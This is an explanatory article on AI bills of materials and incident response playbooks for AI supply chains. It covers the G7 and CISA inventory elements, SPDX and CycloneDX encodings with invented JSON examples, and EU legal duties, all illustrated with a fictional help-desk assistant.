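# AI bills of materials and incident response playbooks for AI supply chains

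## What an AI system is assembled from, and what the two documents are for

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory that lists an AI system's models, datasets, software packages, tools and outside services, and records how they depend on each other. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), the same kind of inventory for ordinary software. An incident response playbook is a written sequence of steps for handling one type of security incident, such as a stolen password or a malicious software update.

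Organisations need both documents because few of them build AI systems from scratch. Most use components made by others, who in turn relied on other people's work. Security specialists call this chain of makers and distributors a supply chain. When a component turns out to be faulty or malicious, an organisation has to find out whether and where it uses that component, and then know what to do next.

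### A help-desk assistant and its parts

The running example is an invented mid-sized company with an invented help-desk assistant. Employees ask the assistant about laptops, passwords and leave, and it answers from the company's help pages or opens a ticket. Each part of the system is a common type.

The system's central component is a language model. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a model whose weights are published is called open-weight. The company did none of the training itself. One developer released a general-purpose base model, and someone else fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset, here a collection of help-desk conversations. A third party then compressed the result by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), so that the model fits on a modest server. The company downloaded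 the compressed file from Hugging Face, the largest public registry of models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of model-loading software, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026.

The system has several other parts besides the model. LiteLLM, an open-source Python package, is the gateway that passes each question to the model that should answer it. Hard questions go to a hosted model, which the company reaches through a provider's interface without ever holding the model's files. A document index stores the help pages in searchable pieces, and the software adds the most relevant pieces to the model's input. An outside firm runs a tool server that lets the model open and change tickets. A model that acts through tools is called an agent.

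| Component | Who makes it | How the company gets it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A model developer | Already inside the fine-tune | Most of the assistant's abilities and habits |
| Fine-tuning dataset | A publisher on Hugging Face | Never; only its effect on the weights arrives | Tone and routines of the answers |
| Compressed fine-tune | Two more Hugging Face accounts | Download of one file | Answers to routine questions |
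| LiteLLM | An open-source project | Installation from PyPI, the Python registry | Routing of questions; it also holds the provider's access keys |
| Hosted model | An AI provider | Over the network | Answers to hard questions |
| Document index | The company | Built from its help pages | Facts in the answers |
| Tool server | An outside firm | Over the network | Changes to tickets |

Some of these dependencies, such as LiteLLM, are direct, meaning that the company chose them. Others are indirect (or transitive), meaning that a chosen component needs them. The indirect ones include the dozens of packages that LiteLLM installs, as well as the base model and the dataset behind the fine-tune.

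If a publisher describes a model's ancestry at all, it is usually in the model card, the accompanying document that covers the model's training, use and limits. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose card has metadata naming the licence, the base model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and one training dataset. Anyone can follow such references upstream where they exist, but this is harder for datasets. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), which covered 2,406 datasets, found their dependency information "considerably more obscure" than that of models.

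*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) shows how much a model card can leave out. It traces the dependencies of four language models with unusually full public documentation, using an AI-driven tool that reads a release's papers, cards and code, notes every model and dataset that contributed, and then does the same for each of those. The chains ran up to eight steps, and between 75% and 82% of the verified dependencies came from outside the organisation that released the model. For instance, SmolLM3's card does not mention Llama, but SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a mathematics dataset whose pages were selected by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings.

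The same study shows that a family tree of weights would miss most of the links between models. Only 28 verified links ran from one model's weights to another's, compared with 350 that ran through work on the training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. Adhikesaven and colleagues call a link "direct" if it affects the weights, however far upstream, which differs from the software usage above. They also tried to build a graph for a single model by hand, and after many hours it was still not reasonably complete. The tool finds only what developers disclosed, so its counts are minimums, and a model with a short published ancestry may have a developer who disclosed little.

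### What a model file can carry

Models are distributed as files, and some file formats can contain code that the user's computer will run. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats into code-based and data-based.

Pickle, the main code-based format, is Python's general way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, those instructions can import and call functions on the user's machine. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model.

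Hugging Face created safetensors to remove that risk. A safetensors file has a short text header describing the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains nothing to execute, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the registry, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The guarantee covers only the weights file, not any Python scripts published with it.

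Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) that were new between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* cites an older study in which downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025. These findings can both be right, because people keep downloading old models for years after new ones have switched format. A company that checks only the models it acquired recently will therefore probably undercount its pickle files.

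The help-desk assistant's model is in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on ordinary hardware. GGUF counts as data-based, but besides the weights, the file usually contains a chat template, a script that arranges the conversation and any tool descriptions into the layout the model learned in training. NobodyWho, which makes software for running such models, points out in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* that the template language is a real programming language, with loops and conditions, and that the application runs the script whenever someone adds a message. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long.

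A template has a much narrower purpose than a pickle, since it assembles text for the model to read. But anyone who edits the template can add instructions to that text, so a malicious GGUF file can do harm even if its weights are unchanged. Safetensors models also need a template, normally stored in a separate file, so checking only the weights will miss a change to it.

A GGUF file can also record some of the information about a model's origins that an inventory needs. The specification from ggml, the project behind the format, recommends but does not require fields for the parent models, the training datasets and the person who compressed the model. The required fields cover technical details such as the model's architecture, so a valid file may contain no record of where the model came from.

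### The SBOM and what it leaves out

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces bills of materials to engineering drawings of the First World War, which itemised the parts of weapons. Software got its own version in 2011 with SPDX, a format for recording packages and their licences. CycloneDX, designed with security vulnerabilities in mind, followed in 2018.

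The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) formalised the SBOM in 2018. In May 2021, an executive order made SBOMs mandatory for software sold to federal agencies, and in July the NTIA defined their minimum contents. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, emerged that December. The library was a hidden dependency in more than ten million software projects, according to a figure cited by Zhang and colleagues. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to produce an SBOM.

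The current US definition is in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with seventeen partner agencies on July 29, 2026. It describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which each component may have components of its own. Every entry should give the component's name, version, producer, licence and relationship to other components. The new minimum includes indirect dependencies as well as the top-level ones that were enough in the 2021 edition.

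An entry also needs something that a computer can match exactly. A package URL, or purl, is a standard identifier made up of the registry, the package name and the version. LiteLLM's purl begins with `pkg:pypi/litellm@` and ends with the version number. A hash is a short value computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so two people whose hashes match have the same file. A digital signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature does not prove that the file is safe, as Hugging Face notes about signed uploads to its own registry.

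A company can use such identifiers to pin LiteLLM, which means fixing it to one exact version or hash so that no new release can enter the system unnoticed. Without pinning, an inventory can be out of date by the next installation.

An ordinary SBOM for the assistant will list LiteLLM, the packages LiteLLM depends on and the program that runs the model, and it may well list nothing else. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files, and defines the component hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact". Weights files and datasets are not executable. Two copies of the assistant could therefore have identical SBOMs but different weights, and one of them could give employees dangerous advice.

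Existing SBOM rules are not enough for AI systems, although some people argue that AI is just another kind of software. The package list alone will reveal a flaw in LiteLLM, but not a tampered model or a poisoned dataset. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to how AI systems are assembled from datasets, training code, weights and the software that runs them, which are loosely connected and often belong to different organisations. Model cards provide some of the missing information, but publishers write their own, and readers cannot use a card to verify that the model or data matches its description.

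CISA wants AI software to include the same minimum elements as other software. It acknowledges that the kind of information found in model cards would be useful, but adds no AI-specific fields. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had published a separate minimum list for AI two months earlier.

### What responders do, and why they need the inventory

Incident response is the organised handling of a security failure. The labels vary, but a common version has six steps: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and learn. A security failure could begin when someone slips malicious code into a LiteLLM release, as attackers have done.

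1. Prepare: before anything happens, the company keeps an inventory, logs and backups, and decides who is in charge.
2. Detect: a security notice or some odd network traffic alerts the staff.
3. Contain: they disconnect the gateway and revoke the access keys it held, so that the damage stops spreading.
4. Eradicate: they remove the bad release and whatever it left behind.
5. Recover: they reinstall a version they trust, issue new keys and watch the system closely.
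6. Learn: they work out how the release got in, and perhaps start pinning.

A playbook turns this outline into instructions for one type of incident. It settles in advance what people tend to decide badly under pressure, such as who may take the assistant offline, which logs to copy before anyone rebuilds the server, and whom the company must notify. The details depend heavily on the component. The company can usually replace a bad package with an earlier good version, but a model with harmful behaviour in its weights may have no good version, and the company then has to switch to another model. With the hosted model, the company can do little more than stop sending questions and call the provider.

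None of these instructions help until the company knows whether it has the component. Staff can search an inventory for it, but if there isn't one, they have to go through servers and ask colleagues what they remember installing. CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve response time, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says much the same about AI SBOMs in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither gives a figure. The claim seems plausible if the inventory is accurate and somebody can find it.

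A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed, but that conclusion is sound only if the list is complete. Suppose the publisher of the help-desk dataset announces that an attacker planted false examples in it. The company searches its SBOM for the dataset's name and finds nothing, because it never downloaded the dataset and the SBOM covers only code. An AIBOM that linked the dataset to the fine-tune, and the fine-tune to the GGUF file on the server, would have shown that the assistant was affected.

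## Deciding what to record

An AIBOM can link the help-desk dataset to the assistant only if someone decided beforehand to record datasets and model ancestry. The main official list of what to record is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. It groups 50 pieces of information, called elements, into seven clusters.

The list grew out of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper on the purpose and properties of such an inventory. The paper gave only an illustrative set of clusters. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the agencies' experts worked out the elements and added, changed and removed some clusters.

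The agencies describe the list as voluntary and open to revision, and ANSSI expects it to be adapted as AI develops. The list supplements the general SBOM elements, so the company still needs a full list of the assistant's software packages. This adds less work than it seems to, because each of the 17 data fields in CISA's general list has a counterpart among the 50 in the AI list. Ten of these counterparts are in the metadata cluster, and the other seven are in the models cluster, with "model" in place of "component".

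### The seven clusters

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself (author, date, version, signature, tool) and the links between components |
| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, ancestry, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, content, origin and sensitivity |
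| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory if there is one |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, a security contact and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Anyone tracing a compromised component will rely on a handful of elements and rarely look at the rest, even though the agencies rate the clusters other than metadata as equally important.

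Most of the metadata elements help readers judge how much to trust the inventory. If attackers publish a malicious LiteLLM release on a Tuesday, an AIBOM timestamped Monday cannot show whether the company installed it. The "generation context" records the stage at which the author collected the data. An inventory made from source code lists what the developers meant to include, while one made from the finished product lists what ended up in it. The author is whoever ran the inventory tool and may not have helped make the component. For example, the company's entry for its downloaded model contains second-hand information.

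The dependency relationship, also in the metadata cluster, is one of the most useful elements. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. By that definition the assistant's base model is not a dependency, since the compressed fine-tune runs without the base model's files. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also includes cases where one component is "largely derived from" another, as the assistant is from its base model. If the company records this relationship and researchers later find a hidden harmful behaviour in the base model, the company can look up which of its models may have inherited it.

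The data flow is the most important element of the system cluster in an emergency. It describes what passes between the system's parts and to outside services. For the assistant, it would show that LiteLLM sends questions to the hosted model's provider. A responder who learns that LiteLLM is compromised can see from this entry which connections to cut and whose access keys to replace. A related element, data usage, covers whether a service logs what users type or trains on it, which the company would want to know if the provider reported a breach.

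The models cluster has two elements for exact matching: the identifier, such as a package URL, and the hash. The agencies kept CISA's "executable" wording for the hash, but their example shows that they mean the hash of the weights or the model file. A matching hash means the company has exactly the file named in a warning. The lack of a match rules out little, because compressing a model produces a new file with a new hash. A warning about the original fine-tune would not match the GGUF file on the company's server, even though that file was made from the fine-tune.

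The company needs the model's ancestry, or lineage, to make that connection. The G7 list has no separate element for lineage and includes it under "model description", along with the model's abilities, weaknesses and software dependencies. People can read a description, but a program searching hundreds of inventories for descendants of one model needs lineage in a separate field. An author should therefore also record lineage as a dependency relationship.

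The datasets cluster includes provenance, which covers where the data came from, how the publisher collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how any synthetic parts were generated. Another element lists the software used to create or filter the dataset and any dataset it largely derives from. Publishers can use these two elements to record the links through training data that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced. For example, the publisher of FineMath could list the classifier that selected its pages, which would reveal the connection to Llama.

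The remaining clusters are less useful in an incident, with a few exceptions. One security element links to the producer's security.txt, a standard website file that lists the contact for reporting flaws. Another links to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system. A link is better than a copied list because people keep finding vulnerabilities after the author finishes the inventory. Uptime and response speed are poor candidates for an AIBOM because they change daily and a monitoring system already records them.

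### Which entries an outsider can check

An inventory entry can be false, either by mistake or because someone lied. The G7 list does not separate entries that readers can verify from those they must take on trust, but this difference determines how far investigators can rely on an entry.

Anyone who holds the GGUF file can work out some entries from the file itself, such as its hash, parameter count and architecture. These entries are the most reliable. But if an attacker changed the model before the company downloaded it, the company will record an accurate hash of the tampered file. That hash is still worth recording, because the company can use it to identify the file if someone later publishes the hash of the bad version.

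The company can check other entries against records that someone else keeps. A registry can confirm that an identifier exists, and a certification body can confirm that it issued a certificate. Licences are harder to check because the uploader chooses which licence to show on a model's page, and may attach a permissive one to a model whose parent has a restrictive licence. The company therefore has to read the parent's licence as well.

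Readers have to take the producer's word for the rest, which includes the training method, the origin of the training data, most security controls and what a provider does with users' questions. Security test results are a partial exception, because anyone with access to the model can repeat a test if the producer names it. Certificates can also partly support statements about security controls if an auditor examined those controls.

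The table below fills in the main elements for the invented assistant.

| Element | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | SHA-256 value of the GGUF file | Compute it from the file |
| Model properties | Transformer, 8 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | Read them from the file |
| Model identifier | Hugging Face address with the exact revision | Compare with the registry |
| Model licence | The fine-tune's licence and the base model's | Read both licence texts |
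| Model lineage | GGUF file from the fine-tune, fine-tune from the base model | Mostly the publishers' word |
| Training properties | Fine-tuning on help-desk conversations | The fine-tuner's word |
| Dataset identifier | Hugging Face address; revision unknown | Compare with the registry |
| Dataset hash | Unknown | Not possible without the copy used in training |
| Dataset provenance | Unknown | Ask the dataset's publisher |
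| System data flow | Employee to LiteLLM, then to the local or hosted model; local model to tool server | The company's own settings and network logs |
| Hosted model hash | Unknown | Not possible without the provider's files |

The company could download the help-desk dataset today and compute a hash, but it should not record that value as the hash of the data used for fine-tuning. The publisher may have changed the dataset since then, in which case the entry would look exact but identify the wrong version.

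Entries marked "unknown" are worth including. CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. It adds that a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The label depends on who writes the inventory, so the same gap can be labeled differently in different inventories. A provider that keeps its training data secret would write "withheld" in its own AIBOM, while the help-desk company, which doesn't know what the data was, would write "unknown".

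Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Buyers will therefore often be unable to get this information for the most widely used models. The memo proposes keeping the fields anyway and marking the gaps, in the hope that visible gaps will put pressure on suppliers. Marking a gap also helps incident responders immediately, because they won't mistake a missing entry for proof that the model never used a particular dataset.

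### Gaps the company has to fill itself

The G7 list has no dedicated element for recording which dataset trained which model. An author can put this in the dataset's description or stretch the dependency relationship to cover it, though the agencies define that relationship as a link between two software components. The company should choose one method and use it consistently. Otherwise its AIBOM could list both the poisoned help-desk dataset and the fine-tune without showing that the fine-tune was trained on that dataset.

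None of the thirteen model elements covers the file format, so an AIBOM could include all of them without showing whether a model is a pickle file, which can run code when it loads. The list also omits chat templates. The hash of a GGUF file covers the template inside it, but a company that uses safetensors should record a separate hash for the template file.

The agencies deliberately left out a separate element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it can decide and do without a person. They acknowledged that it would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but noted that jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. This is a serious gap for agents. If the assistant can only open tickets, a compromised model can disrupt the ticket queue, but if the tool server also lets it reset passwords, the same compromise could give an attacker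 access to employees' accounts. The company should therefore record what each tool allows the model to do, even though the list does not include it.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an inventory by itself is not sufficient to improve security, and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The company also needs to keep its AIBOM up to date. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every software version, and a corrected one when the author finds an error or learns something new about a component. By the same logic, the company should update the AIBOM when it replaces the GGUF file, even if no code has changed.

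### What the law requires

Two EU laws require related records, although neither requires an AIBOM as such. Both laws are in force, but they apply later than that status implies and later than many guides written before mid-2026 suggest.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is in force, but its SBOM requirement for hardware and software makers does not apply until December 11, 2027. The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies, according to noze's guide to the law, *Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer could therefore comply by listing LiteLLM but not the packages it installs, which would fall short of CISA's minimum. The SBOM is part of the product's technical documentation, according to the text of Annex VII on Springlex, so buyers may not receive a copy.

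Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show authorities and official assessors that the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the minimum contents, which include, where relevant, datasheets describing the training data's provenance and main characteristics and how the data was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. Much of this overlaps with the G7 datasets cluster. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 guidance could help organisations meet at least some obligations under the Act.

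The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. By October they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore know broadly what to document, but do not yet have a full set of official standards showing how.

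The help-desk company probably has neither duty. It built the assistant for its own staff and does not sell it, so it is unlikely to count as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. Answering questions about laptops is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act, though screening job applicants usually is. The company may still benefit from any such records its suppliers have to keep, but only if it can persuade the suppliers to share the contents.

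### Getting suppliers to publish

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson try to explain why so few suppliers provide AIBOMs and what would change that. Friedman led US government work on SBOMs at the NTIA and CISA, so the memo draws heavily on how SBOMs spread.

In their view, AIBOMs are stuck because suppliers and toolmakers do not know what to produce without an agreed minimum, and buyers do not know what to ask for. Solving only one of these problems could fail. If experts negotiate a minimum list that no buyers are waiting for, the work may become academic and have no deadline. But if governments require AIBOMs before there is an agreed list, each customer may demand something different, and suppliers who have to prepare the same data in several forms will probably fight the requirement.

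The memo does not accept the G7 list as the agreed minimum. The objection that an explicitly non-mandatory list can hardly be a minimum is weak, because CISA's SBOM minimum creates no new requirements either, and Friedman and Leiserson hold up its 2021 predecessor as the model to follow. Buyers and legislators can make a voluntary list binding by referring to it. A better objection is that some elements are too open-ended. One supplier could answer "security controls" with a line and another with a hundred pages, and no program could compare the two. Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the agencies for drawing up the list without the broad participation from industry and other users that helped build support for the SBOM.

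The memo's own starting point is much shorter, with nine basic fields for each model and nine for each dataset, on top of a full SBOM. Lineage is a separate field for models. The memo also distinguishes between a model's supplier, which provided it to the user, and its origin, the organisation that created it. For the assistant, the supplier is the account that uploaded the GGUF file, and the origin is the base model's developer. If attackers take over the uploader's account, the problem will be visible only in the supplier field.

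Another five fields are useful but harder to fill in consistently:

- a dataset's underlying sources
- the datasets it derives from
- its country of origin
- its processing history
- a model's role in the system

Even some of the basic fields are difficult to record. Country of origin, for example, is hard to state for the many datasets that combine material from several countries. A hash works well for one fixed file but badly for a huge or constantly changing collection of documents.

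A company starting from nothing should probably begin with the shorter list, because people are more likely to keep 18 fields accurate than 50. It should add the G7 data-flow element, which the memo's list lacks, and the file formats and tool permissions that neither list includes. It can add the remaining G7 elements when somebody has a use for them.

To create demand, Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and other buyers start with a modest contract term. The supplier would have to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system, detailed enough to assess quickly whether a new vulnerability affects it. It would not yet have to hand the inventory over. The payment card industry's security standard already has a similar rule for software. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, buyers, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum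 contents of an AIBOM. The memo's model legislation gives officials 540 days to finalise that list and another 180 days to write it into procurement rules, so the full requirement would be about two years away even if a legislature acted at once.

The obvious weakness of the first stage is that customers would have to trust that the private inventory exists and is good enough. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification could reduce the risk. A buyer can also test a supplier with little effort by asking whether its product contains a particular component and timing the answer.

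The evidence for the plan is mostly the history of the SBOM. After the US government and industry agreed on a minimum, a market and a body of rules developed. More than 24 commercial and open-source products were signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and one industry tracker counted 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations by June 2026. This history does not show that AI developers would disclose their training data under similar pressure. A list of software packages usually reveals little of commercial value, while a developer may regard its choice of training data as one of its main advantages. Contract terms therefore seem more likely to produce good records of software, model versions and suppliers than of training data.

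Contracts also don't cover everyone in the assistant's supply chain. The help-desk company can propose the term to the firm that runs its tool server, and perhaps to the hosted model's provider, although a mid-sized customer may have little bargaining power there. It has no negotiated contract with the Hugging Face account holders who fine-tuned and compressed its model. Friedman and Leiserson say that suppliers should be reluctant to use components without basic information on identity, provenance and integrity. Users of free models may have no way to press for documentation except by declining to download models that lack it.

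## Choosing a file format: SPDX or CycloneDX

A company that knows what to record still needs a file format that other organisations' software can read. The two main choices are SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, which belongs to OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Both were designed to describe ordinary software and later added support for models and datasets. Either can record a model's identifier, hash, licence, base model and training data, which are the entries responders need most. The choice depends largely on which versions a company's tools can write, because older versions of both formats lack dedicated fields for AI components.

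### SPDX: entries joined by relationships

SPDX groups its fields into profiles, each for one purpose such as licensing or security. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile. The examples below follow the version 3.0.1 specification (SPDX, 2024), whose scope includes AI and datasets.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) describes how a working group wrote the AI and Dataset profiles. It reports 36 new fields in total, but lists 20 for the AI profile and 18 for the Dataset profile, which add up to 38, probably because the profiles share some fields. The model fields include the type of model, its training process, test metrics, limitations, known biases and energy use. The dataset fields include size, collection method, preprocessing and whether the data contains sensitive personal information.

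Few of these fields are mandatory. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* requires a model entry to include a supplier, release time, version, purpose and download location, and all five come from the profiles for ordinary software. A valid entry can therefore omit everything about the model's training.

SPDX links entries through separate records called relationships. Each has a starting point, a type and one or more targets, as in "model trainedOn dataset". SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines about 60 types. The most useful ones for the assistant are `trainedOn`, `testedOn`, `descendantOf` and `dependsOn`. No type means "fine-tuned from" or "compressed from", so the author has to use `descendantOf` for both and explain the method in a free-text field, SPDX's *informationAboutTraining*. A program can then find every descendant of a tampered base model, but a person has to read that field to learn how each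 one was made.

The `hasDataFile` type is easy to misuse because its official examples include AI model files, but it does not imply a dependency. The company should link the assistant to its model with `dependsOn`, because a search for the assistant's dependencies could miss a model linked only through `hasDataFile`.

The entries below describe the assistant's GGUF file. All names, dates and hashes are invented.

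```json
[
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:helpdesk-model",
    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "name": "helpdesk-q4.gguf",
    "suppliedBy": "urn:example:uploader",
    "releaseTime": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
    "verifiedUsing": [{
      "type": "Hash",
      "algorithm": "sha256",
      "hashValue": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef"
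    }],
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
    "software_packageVersion": "a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4",
    "software_packageUrl": "pkg:huggingface/example-uploader/helpdesk-gguf@a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4#helpdesk-q4.gguf",
    "software_downloadLocation": "hf://example-uploader/helpdesk-gguf/helpdesk-q4.gguf"
  },
  {
    "type": "simplelicensing_LicenseExpression",
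    "spdxId": "urn:example:apache",
    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "simplelicensing_licenseExpression": "Apache-2.0"
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship", "spdxId": "urn:example:r1",
    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "from": "urn:example:helpdesk-model",
    "relationshipType": "hasDeclaredLicense",
    "to": ["urn:example:apache"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship", "spdxId": "urn:example:r2",
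    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "from": "urn:example:helpdesk-model",
    "relationshipType": "hasConcludedLicense",
    "to": ["urn:example:apache"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship", "spdxId": "urn:example:r3",
    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "from": "urn:example:helpdesk-model",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:base-model"]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship", "spdxId": "urn:example:r4",
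    "creationInfo": "_:creationinfo",
    "from": "urn:example:helpdesk-model",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:helpdesk-dataset"]
  }
]
```

These entries belong in the file's `@graph` list. The complete file also needs a context line that identifies the SPDX version, the creation details that `_:creationinfo` refers to, and entries for the uploader, the base model and the dataset. To save space, the example leaves out the uncompressed fine-tune that comes between the GGUF file and the base model. A real AIBOM should include it.

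SPDX's *AI* requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence relationship for every model, and SPDX's *Dataset* has the same rule for datasets. The declared licence is the one found in the component, and the concluded licence is the inventory author's own judgement. The inventory can therefore record the licence an uploader declared, even if the company disagrees with it. The minimal example on the SPDX AI Working Group's website lacks both licence relationships, a supplier and a release time, so anyone who copies it will need to add them.

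### CycloneDX: a component with a model card inside

CycloneDX has covered AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023. A model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, and its training and performance details go in a model card embedded in the same entry. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to fill in both.

The component usually stands for a whole Hugging Face repository, but a package URL can also identify one file within it. For example, the repository Qwen3-8B-GGUF contains several compressed versions of one model. Adding `#` and the file name to the package URL identifies a specific version. The help-desk company should do this, since only one version is on its server.

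The base model goes under `pedigree` in a list of ancestors, each of which can have its own ancestors. The author can describe a dataset inside the model card, which suits private data or small extracts, or in a separate component of type `data` that the card refers to. OWASP CycloneDX prefers the separate component for most security work because it can hold the dataset's own history. It also lets several models share one dataset entry.

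```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "helpdesk-model",
      "name": "helpdesk-q4.gguf",
      "version": "a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-uploader/helpdesk-gguf@a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4#helpdesk-q4.gguf",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
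        "content": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef"
      }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-base-8b",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-base-8b"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
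          "datasets": [{ "ref": "helpdesk-dataset" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "helpdesk-dataset",
      "name": "helpdesk-conversations"
    }
  ]
}
```

This file is complete. It is shorter than the SPDX version partly because CycloneDX requires so little. The CycloneDX schema (the rules a validator applies) requires only two top-level fields, the format's name and version, so a file with no components would pass.

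Validation also doesn't check whether the entries are true. One example in the OWASP CycloneDX guide gives a model a test score of 58.2 and a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, but a validator would not detect the error. The guide's examples are pseudocode, with comments and occasional missing commas, so they are not suitable for pasting into a real file.

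The CycloneDX model card is based on a Google toolkit for TensorFlow models that has since been archived, and it lacks fields for many features of language models. CycloneDX fills these gaps with properties, which are pairs of a name and a value. Its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* lists official property names for the parameter count, the compression level and the chat template, among others. The company can use the chat template property to record the template, which the G7 list omits.

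Properties work only if everyone uses the same names, and the official documents are inconsistent. The taxonomy defines a property called `tune_method`, but its example uses `tuning_method`. It also defines `language`, while the guide uses `languages`. A program that searches for one spelling will miss entries that use the other.

CycloneDX 1.7 is still the current version. OWASP released it in October 2025, and Ecma International published the formal standard on December 10 of that year, according to its *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025). Most of the additions concern cryptography and patents, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 released*. The most useful addition for AI is the citation, which records where a piece of information came from and who is responsible for it. The help-desk company could cite the publisher's model card for the training data and its own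 calculation for the hash, so that readers can see which entry relies on someone else's claim.

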